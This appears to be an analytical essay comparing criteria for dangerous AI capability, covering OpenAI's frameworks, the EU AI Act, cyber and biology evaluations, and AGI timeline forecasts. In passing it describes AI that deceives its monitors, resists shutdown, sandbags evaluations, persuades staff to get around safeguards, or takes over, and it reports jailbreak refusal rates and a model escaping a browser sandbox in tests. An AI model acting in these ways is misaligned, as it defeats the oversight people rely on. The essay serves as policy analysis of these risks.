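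The threshold for self-improvement has two parts because one of them, the speed of progress, could give a warning too late. OpenAI's example of progress at five times the 2024 rate is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. If the company waited for three months of progress at that speed, it would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the threshold required a halt. Spotting a superhuman research agent could give an earlier warning, but the studies of AI research agents found that judgment is the hardest part of research to test.

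A fivefold speedup would also be very hard to reach if computing power limits research. In Epoch's illustration, even unlimited research labour would make progress only about five times as fast. AI could therefore automate nearly all of OpenAI's research without meeting the speed condition.

### European law and other companies' policies

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts with how advanced a model is overall. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Officials can check the amount of computation before anyone agrees on how to test for danger, but a small model built for hacking might fall below that threshold. The comparison also changes as the most advanced models improve, even though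 an older model that can help make a weapon remains just as dangerous.

The Act's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, directs them to examine four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. The EU therefore uses general capability to decide which models need close attention and a list of harms to decide what to examine in them.

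OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets the European rules and a Californian law, has a much lower bar for harm than the company's Preparedness Framework. It includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would count, but it would not meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm unless it also injured many more people or did enormous economic damage.

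The cyber and biological tiers largely repeat OpenAI's existing thresholds. The new framework also has tiers for loss of control, based on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive the people monitoring it. The framework has no graded tiers for manipulation yet. OpenAI says it is still exploring how to assess this risk, and that monitoring how people use a released model may work better than testing it beforehand.

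Companies also choose different baselines. An early version of Anthropic's policy, which Karnofsky quotes and Anthropic has since rewritten, compared a model with the search engines and textbooks available at the time. That kind of baseline changes as search engines add AI. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for biology, comparing every model's help to the tools available in 2021.

OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if it confirms that another company has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more careful than its rival. The reasoning is that refusing to help an attacker prevents little if the attacker can get the same help from another model. However, several companies could each lower their standards in response to one careless rival.

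### The step an attacker lacks

Whatever the threshold, a model's effect on risk depends on what attackers could already do. CSIS compares an attacker's skills, money, materials and contacts to a ladder leading to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes possible. AI matters most when it supplies what the attacker lacks. For example, a government laboratory may lack only a design, while a novice with the same design would still need equipment and experience using it.

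Suppose an attack has three steps, and an attacker has a 5% chance of success at one, 50% at another and 80% at the last. If the chances are independent, the attack succeeds 2% of the time. AI that guaranteed success at the easiest step would raise this to 2.5%, while AI that guaranteed the hardest would raise it to 40%. If one step is impossible for the attacker, such as obtaining enriched uranium, help with the other steps doesn't increase the chance of success.

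The number of people who attempt an attack also matters. AI could double the expected number of successful attacks by encouraging twice as many attempts, even if each attacker's chance of success stayed the same. A test that measures only how well one person performs with AI would not detect this increase.

The analysis works best when evaluators know every route to the harm. A capable model might find a route that avoids the missing step, or help the attacker hire someone who can do it. OpenAI therefore tests both whether a model can answer questions and whether it can use online tools to obtain materials.

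Evaluators also need to specify whose abilities they are testing. In August 2026, researchers reported that they had used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 produced working viruses. This required experts, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory work, so it is better evidence of what AI adds to a skilled team than to a novice.

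### What novices achieved in the laboratory

AI helps novices a great deal in written tests. In one experiment that CSIS describes, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Because odds differ from probabilities, a 10% success rate in the internet group would mean a rate of about 34% in the AI group, not 47%.

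Hong and colleagues tested whether help of this kind carries over to practical work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about four people versus five, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

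The trial is much better evidence against a huge benefit than against a moderate one. By the standard formula, a trial with groups of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 22%. It could easily miss a rise to 12%, which would nearly double the number of successful novices. The trial also doesn't show what newer models can do or how much they help experts.

The laboratory study comes close to Karnofsky's demanding test for biological weapons, and its result is a reason not to rely on written tests. In June 2025, OpenAI said that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. In the study, models from about the same time made no detectable difference to whether novices could finish the laboratory work. OpenAI may still have been right to prepare early, since a mistaken delay does far less harm than a pandemic. But a precautionary warning is weaker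 evidence of danger than a laboratory test in which a model helps novices succeed.

### Crossing a cyber threshold

Cyber evaluations and real cyberattacks both take place on computers, so there is no gap like the one between written advice and laboratory work. According to CSIS, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. Such rapid growth makes it risky to set a threshold and then wait a year before testing again. However, longer tasks aren't necessarily more damaging, and a real target may notice an intruder and respond.

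OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had become its first model to reach Critical. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On this test, Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

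In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the computer running it. In an operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. These results are strong evidence of an unusual ability, but they are narrower than OpenAI's threshold, which refers to many critical systems. OpenAI also ran the assessment and made the final judgment itself.

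Some outsiders thought OpenAI should have acted sooner. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog, who both thought the model behind the attack on Hugging Face appeared to meet the Critical definition. The model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in that incident. If the critics were right, OpenAI had a Critical model before it said so, and its rule about halting development should already have applied. A threshold like this is a weak constraint if the company that wants to continue development also decides whether its model has reached it.

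Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, tightened security around training and restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers. It restarted a large training run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3, after concluding that the safeguards were sufficient.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI also uses other filters and monitoring, which should catch some of these attempts, so the overall protection is hard to judge from the refusal rate.

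Cyber skills can also help defenders. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working attacks for 588 previously unknown flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The company had also sent Linux's developers 304 critical findings, with proposed repairs. Whether such a discovery protects or endangers users depends on whether the repair or an attack reaches them first. OpenAI's threshold measures how well a model can attack, but not how quickly defenders can use it to fix flaws.

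### A framework under revision

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that new models required an approach beyond the existing framework. Yet Astra reached Critical under the old version, which OpenAI was still using in late October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) said that the April 2025 thresholds applied to Terra, a new model.

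Terra's release shows why the thresholds need revision. Eight weeks after announcing that Astra was Critical, OpenAI made Terra available to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and education users at a tenth of Astra's price per token. Because Critical is the highest level, the rating can't distinguish the first model to reach it from a later one that is far more dangerous, or an expensive model that few people can use from a cheap one available to millions.

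At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that companies agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal was for the whole industry and would not replace OpenAI's own framework. It would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

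OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Using it to judge danger would bring the company closer to the view that general intelligence is what matters, because nobody would need to predict which harm a more capable model might cause. But perplexity would be a poor measure of danger by itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

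### Four risks put through the tests

Applying the same tests to different kinds of risk makes OpenAI's choices easier to judge. The company tracks biological weapons and self-improvement, which implies that both pass all five tests. It excludes persuasion without saying exactly which tests persuasion fails, and its framework includes no judgment on job loss. In the table, "company" marks what OpenAI has stated or implied, and "inferred" marks a judgment based on the wording of its tests.

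| Test | Biological weapons | AI self-improvement | Mass persuasion | Slow job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes (company) | Yes (company) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Measurable | Yes (company) | Yes (company) | Partly (inferred) | Partly (inferred) |
| Severe | Yes (company) | Yes (company) | Unclear (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |
| Net new | Yes (company) | Yes (company) | Probably (inferred) | Probably (inferred) |
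| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes (company) | Yes (company) | Sometimes (inferred) | Usually not (inferred) |
| Result | Tracked (company) | Tracked (company) | Excluded (company) | Excluded (inferred) |

Biological weapons fit the tests well, since an engineered disease could kill many people quickly and nobody could undo the deaths. Self-improvement is a less obvious fit because faster research does not injure anyone by itself. OpenAI tracks it because it might create new dangers faster than people could find and control them. This is a good reason, but it depends on a longer and less certain chain of events than the case for tracking biological weapons does.

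Persuasion could also lead indirectly to severe harm. Karnofsky worries that AI might persuade a company's employees to help it get around the company's safeguards. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk under its previous evaluation system, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies would have to come from society as a whole. It bans the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates misuse.

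These reasons apply more strongly to ordinary propaganda than to manipulation of the few people who control an AI system. The harm from an election decided by AI propaganda would also be hard to measure in deaths or dollars, and a country might be unable to reverse the result before the next election. The effects in persuasion experiments fade, which is some reassurance that opinions won't change lastingly, but propaganda could still decide an election if its effects lasted until people voted.

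Job loss could reach OpenAI's financial threshold when measured by lost wages alone. If four million people each lost $50,000 a year, the total would be $200 billion a year. But some of that money would go to employers as profit or to customers as lower prices, so the net economic damage could be much smaller. The harm would also usually develop over years, and governments could respond with benefits, retraining or new taxes.

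### What the tests can miss

Requiring measurability favours some dangers over others. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons out of its tracked areas partly because nobody can study their development fully without access to classified information. It also said that a model cannot supply fissile material or specialised equipment. That reason is unrelated to measurement, so OpenAI might have moved nuclear weapons out even if good tests existed.

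Persuasion is a counterexample because researchers can measure its short-term effects quite well. Karnofsky chose his persuasion tripwire partly because it was easy to turn into a concrete test. OpenAI excluded persuasion mainly because of how it defines severe harm, so better experiments might not change its decision.

Ease of testing also affects how much evidence there is within the tracked areas. A company can run thousands of hacking tests on computers and score them automatically, but a biology trial requires a laboratory, many participants and months of work. By the time researchers publish it, companies have released newer models. As a result, some of the clearest evidence of danger concerns hacking, even though Karnofsky thought the case for catastrophic damage was weaker there. AI may be more dangerous in hacking than in biology at present, but the difference in evidence makes the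 gap look larger than it is.

Developers have good reason to want measurable thresholds, because a promise to stop development means little if nobody can tell when it applies. A vague danger could justify stopping every model or none. OpenAI also keeps a list of "Research Categories" for dangers that do not yet pass its tests, including nuclear weapons, AI that copies itself and resists shutdown, and AI that deliberately does badly in evaluations. The company commits to studying these dangers and developing better tests for them. This is a sensible compromise, though the listed dangers have no High or Critical thresholds of their own.

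Some slow harms meet the requirement for sudden or irremediable harm, because either condition is enough. If automation gradually took away people's influence until they could no longer recover it, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the result would be irremediable. This harm would be less likely to meet the measurability requirement, because it would depend on how many companies and governments replaced people and what they did once they no longer relied on them, which no test of a single model could determine.

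A developer can reasonably reply that delaying one model would do little to prevent such a change, and that governments can track employment, wages and political power directly. Slow change also gives people time to respond, though competition might prevent them.

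## How the choice of criterion changes priorities

A company that tests its models for help with weapons and a government that tracks wages are unlikely to worry about the same AI systems. Three imagined systems make the difference easier to see:

- The mathematician is better than any person at mathematics and programming, but it cannot manage a project that lasts more than a few days.
- The office worker does every remote office job as reliably as a good employee, but it never discovers anything.
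- The biology tool designs biological agents, such as viruses, and can do nothing else.

### Three systems under six criteria

| Criterion | Ranks first | Why | What could change the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating science and technology | Mathematician | It produces new ideas, the scarce input to research | Routine work might take up most of researchers' time |
| Automating AI research | Mathematician | Much of the work is programming with a quick score, and people could manage the longer projects | Judgment over months might be what limits progress |
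| Broad automation | Office worker | It does paid work in almost every industry | It might cost more to run than a person |
| General intelligence | Office worker, narrowly | It copes with many more kinds of problem | It might be unable to learn a job that its developer had not trained it for |
| Power over others | Mathematician | It could hack well and widen its owner's lead in AI | A ruler might use the office worker to replace officials who would refuse orders |
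| Catastrophic harm | Biology tool | It could help to kill many people, and nobody could undo the deaths | Its users might lack the laboratory skill to make what it designs |

The mathematician comes first under three criteria, but it isn't necessarily the most important system overall. It ranks high for science and for power partly because it could speed up AI research, so the three results are not independent. The general intelligence result also matters less than the other two, because MIRI would probably say that none of the three systems is a general reasoner. The office worker, for example, cannot do original science, and the mathematician cannot do most other things.

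The ranking also depends on which other systems exist. Suppose reasoning and programming take up 60% of a research project, coordination and paperwork 30%, and experiments 10%. The project becomes 2.5 times faster if only the mathematician does its part instantly, and 1.4 times faster if only the office worker does. If both do, it becomes ten times faster, because each removes the bottleneck that limited the other. An evaluator who tested them separately would badly underestimate what a company could do with both.

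Today's leading systems, which can prove new theorems but often need help with research tasks that take hours, most resemble the mathematician.

### Forecasts for different milestones

Each criterion comes with its own milestone, so two people can give dates decades apart while agreeing about how fast AI is improving.

The earliest dates are for AI research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

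Forecasts for general AI are a little later. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" system in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The weaker definition covers holding a convincing text conversation, doing school mathematics and playing an old video game. The stronger one includes assembling a model car, which requires a robot.

Forecasts for work are later still. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It uses "full automation of labour" to mean that people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply. Its newest survey dates from December 2024 but came out only in September 2026. The median dates were 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation,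 according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

A panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a demanding definition of AGI. To meet it, a product on sale has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

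| Milestone | Forecasters | Central forecast | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | AI research automation |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | General intelligence |
| First general AI system | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | General intelligence |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 | Broad automation |
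| AGI by the demanding definition | Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Broad automation |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 | Broad automation |

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The date of 2050 is the median assuming they do, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

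The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues isolates the effect of the definition, because the same people answered for several thresholds at the same time. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do half of all human tasks within 10 years, 90% of them within 25 years and 99% within 50. Raising the threshold from 50% to 99% of tasks therefore added 40 years. Requiring one broadly capable system instead of a collection of narrow ones added 7.5 years at the 90% threshold and nothing at 99%.

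The 56-year gap in the AI Impacts survey, like the gaps in earlier rounds, is harder to explain, because machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey are unsure why the gap is so large, though wording and definitions may contribute. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, concluded from a similar gap in the 2016 survey that respondents were not thinking very hard. He also noticed that they expected machines to do every task by about 2061 but to automate AI research in about 2104, which is inconsistent because AI research is one of those tasks.

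Disagreement about speed is easier to see when the definition stays the same. The median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in late 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2028. The experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2037. Progress so far fits the earlier dates better. In spring 2026 the experts expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks at this success rate by the end of the year, and a model had reached 3.1 hours by May.

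Other disputes are about the present. In a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 22% thought that AGI already existed and 24% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Disagreement about whether AGI already exists must come from different definitions of the term or different views of how good current systems are. The sample is too small to tell us much about the whole field.

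The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also don't seem to think that AI's largest effects require AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would match or exceed agriculture's by 2040. They gave AGI, by the demanding definition, only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. The comparison is rough, because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. But if it holds, many of them expect a transformation that doesn't require AI to outdo professionals in every office job.

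None of these milestones gives a date for capabilities that bring power over others. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of an AI Impacts post objected that AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone observed high-level machine intelligence or full automation. A system that excelled at hacking and weapons research might gain that advantage while still unable to run a restaurant.

### METR's time horizon

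Many short forecasts rely on METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's chance of success, p, falls as tasks get longer, roughly along this curve:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as t increases. Both t and h measure human working time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

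The length of task an AI system can handle depends heavily on the required success rate. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 3.1 hours. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, k is about 0.84, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. This last figure is a rough extrapolation far beyond the data, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. But it shows why a system that can finish two days' work about half the time might still be a poor replacement for an employee.

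The time horizon is most useful for tracking the automation of AI research, since much of that work is software. Even for this purpose, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes huge weaknesses in the measure. Nobody knows which time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend will speed up, so their predicted dates differ vastly.

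Some researchers prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A speedup of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so they estimate how quickly the gain above 1 doubles. For example, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the gain doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast after six months, three times after a year and five times after 18 months. The method assumes that the trend continues, and programmers may misjudge how much AI helps them.

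In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the time horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. Evaluators choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out many of the messy parts of ordinary work. He reports that on OpenAI's internal tasks, the length of task AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts implied. He had little data from Anthropic, which reports the fastest automation but has published less detail, so his evidence may not apply there.

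On November 5, four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic reported that the company was making progress very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Lifland and colleagues add that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI alone accounts for a speedup of about 1.7 times.

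This estimate is stronger evidence than Anthropic's ratings of its own work because outsiders made it. But METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, where Naam expects AI to look best. Anthropic also removed the most important data from the public version, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors, so other researchers cannot check the result. The estimate still persuaded the AI Futures Project. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. By November, he and his colleagues all thought 2027 was likely.

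### Matching measures to criteria

| Measure | What it tracks | Criterion it serves best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Length of well-defined tasks, mostly in software | AI research automation | Messy work, physical work, narrow dangers |
| Tests with unsolved problems, such as FrontierMath Erdős | Ability to find something new in one field | Automating science | Everything else that research involves |
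| Revenue and adoption | What customers pay for and how many use it | Broad automation | Unreleased systems, uses that earn no money |
| Speed-up of AI companies' staff | AI's help with current research | AI research automation | Limits on computing power, whether the results matter |
| Laboratory trials with novices | What AI adds to an inexperienced attacker | Catastrophic harm | Help for experts, newer models |

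The mathematician would stand out in a test with unsolved problems, and the office worker's effect would soon show up in revenue. The biology tool's ability might show up only in a laboratory trial. It might sell only a few licences to research institutes, and it could not attempt the software tasks METR uses to measure time horizon. A government that relied on the time horizon as its only warning sign would therefore overlook the system that ranks first under the catastrophe criterion.

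General intelligence and power over others have no good measures yet. Testing how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar job would help measure general intelligence, but no test of a single model can measure power, because power depends on what everyone else has.

### Policies that follow from each criterion

MIRI regards superintelligence as the decisive danger, so it wants to stop anyone from building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes how MIRI's governance team thinks this could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned new training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which European law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would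 need neither. People could keep using existing AI.

The coalition would also track AI chips and inspect data centres. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be a very slow way to break the ban.

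Better training methods would gradually weaken the limit. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a run at the limit would achieve as much as a run with 27 times the computation would today. The coalition would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research, because progress after that could be too fast to control.

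They want a halt mainly because they fear that superintelligent systems would pursue their own goals and take over. They argue that a halt would also help with mass unemployment and misuse, but it would not fully solve either. Firms could keep replacing staff with existing models, and a developer could build the biology tool without permission if its training took fewer than 10^22 operations.

Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will does not yet exist. They also think a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In a poll of 2,064 American adults that month,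 48% favoured pausing AI development and 31% opposed it. People who favour a pause may not support international inspectors or a ban lasting decades.

Developers who judge capabilities by catastrophic harm usually prefer safeguards for particular dangers. Karnofsky's tripwires and OpenAI's five tests are examples. Under this approach, the biology tool would be strictly controlled, and a company could sell the AI office worker freely. This sacrifices far less than a halt would, but it requires people to identify each danger in advance, which might be impossible with AI that reasons better than they do.

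People who focus on broad automation care more about income and political influence. Charles Jones points out that a much richer world could afford to redistribute, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about whether people without jobs could still insist on their share. The AI Futures Project also wants to prepare for job loss, although its forecasts centre on AI research. According to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, the group's "Plan A" would tax the proceeds of automation and pay a yearly sum to people who lose their jobs. It would also use global rules to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and would open data centres to outside inspection.

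Concern about automated AI research extends well beyond such forecasters. Chan's colleagues on the paper include the economist Anton Korinek, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, has gone furthest among those who want limits. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until security and control are much better. Mother Jones calls fears of a disaster so soon an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom think in terms of years, not months.

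OpenAI's framework already has a limit of this kind, since a Critical rating for self-improvement should halt development. According to *2027*, a personal blog post by The Random Archivist, OpenAI gave a model called Astra 6.2 a High rating in this area in November, which requires strong security but no halt.

Experts have not agreed on one of these priorities. In a study by MIT researchers, 272 experts each named their top three concerns from a list of 24 risks. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%, followed by concentration of power at 24% and disinformation at 22%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

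### The order of arrival

If the capabilities arrived within a few months of one another, the choice of criterion would make little difference to when people should prepare. A sign that one was close would mean the others were close too. Policymakers would still have to divide their money between, say, vaccines and unemployment benefits, but they could not safely postpone either. If the capabilities arrive years apart, the order in which they arrive matters much more.

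Kokotajlo expects companies to automate coding and AI research first. He expects the resulting systems to improve themselves into superintelligence, and mass unemployment to begin between 2028 and 2030. *AI 2027* has a similar order. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, hostile AI in the scenario could act against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. The scenario puts the intelligence explosion around 2027, so broad automation would come too late to serve as a warning of the explosion.

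This order is plausible because AI research is unusually easy to test and profitable to automate, and METR's findings at Anthropic add some support.

Erdil and Barnett expect most ordinary jobs to be automated before research, because they think fully automating research requires nearly every skill that other work does. Naam's data partly support this view. If real research is much messier than the tests, AI may need to be as reliable as an office worker before it can run a laboratory's projects alone. But many office jobs are messy too, so his data may mean that all automation will take longer, rather than that research will be automated last.

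Karnofsky warns against assuming that AI will take over jobs in a convenient order. It would be "polite", he writes, if AI first replaced truck drivers, then teachers, then doctors and finally scientists, because everyone would see the change coming. But computers beat the best human at chess in 1997, long before they could reliably tell photos of dogs from photos of cats. He also suggests that AI might match the hardest thinking of insects, then mice, then monkeys, then humans, in which case it might show little sign of being able to do science until shortly before it could. The same uncertainty is a reason to doubt confident forecasts that AI will automate research before other work.

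Both sides could be partly right, since a field can start to be automated early but finish late. AI research already seems more automated than most of the economy, but its last parts, such as judging which projects are worthwhile, could still take longer to automate than all of bookkeeping.

Even if policymakers knew the order in which AI capabilities would arrive, they might need to prepare for a later one first, because some preparations take longer than others. Suppose that automated AI research will arrive in 2030 and its safeguards take two years to build, while broad automation will cause mass job loss in 2038 and a new benefits system takes six years to build. Work on the safeguards should start by 2028 and work on the benefits system by 2032. But if automated research brings broad automation forward to 2033, work on the benefits system has to start by 2027, before work on the safeguards,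 even though the job loss still comes later.

Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is inadequate if it needs more time than that, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. MacAskill and Moorhouse's broader agenda prepares for many problems at once, so it also depends less on getting the order right. But a government that prepares for every order at once has less to spend on each.
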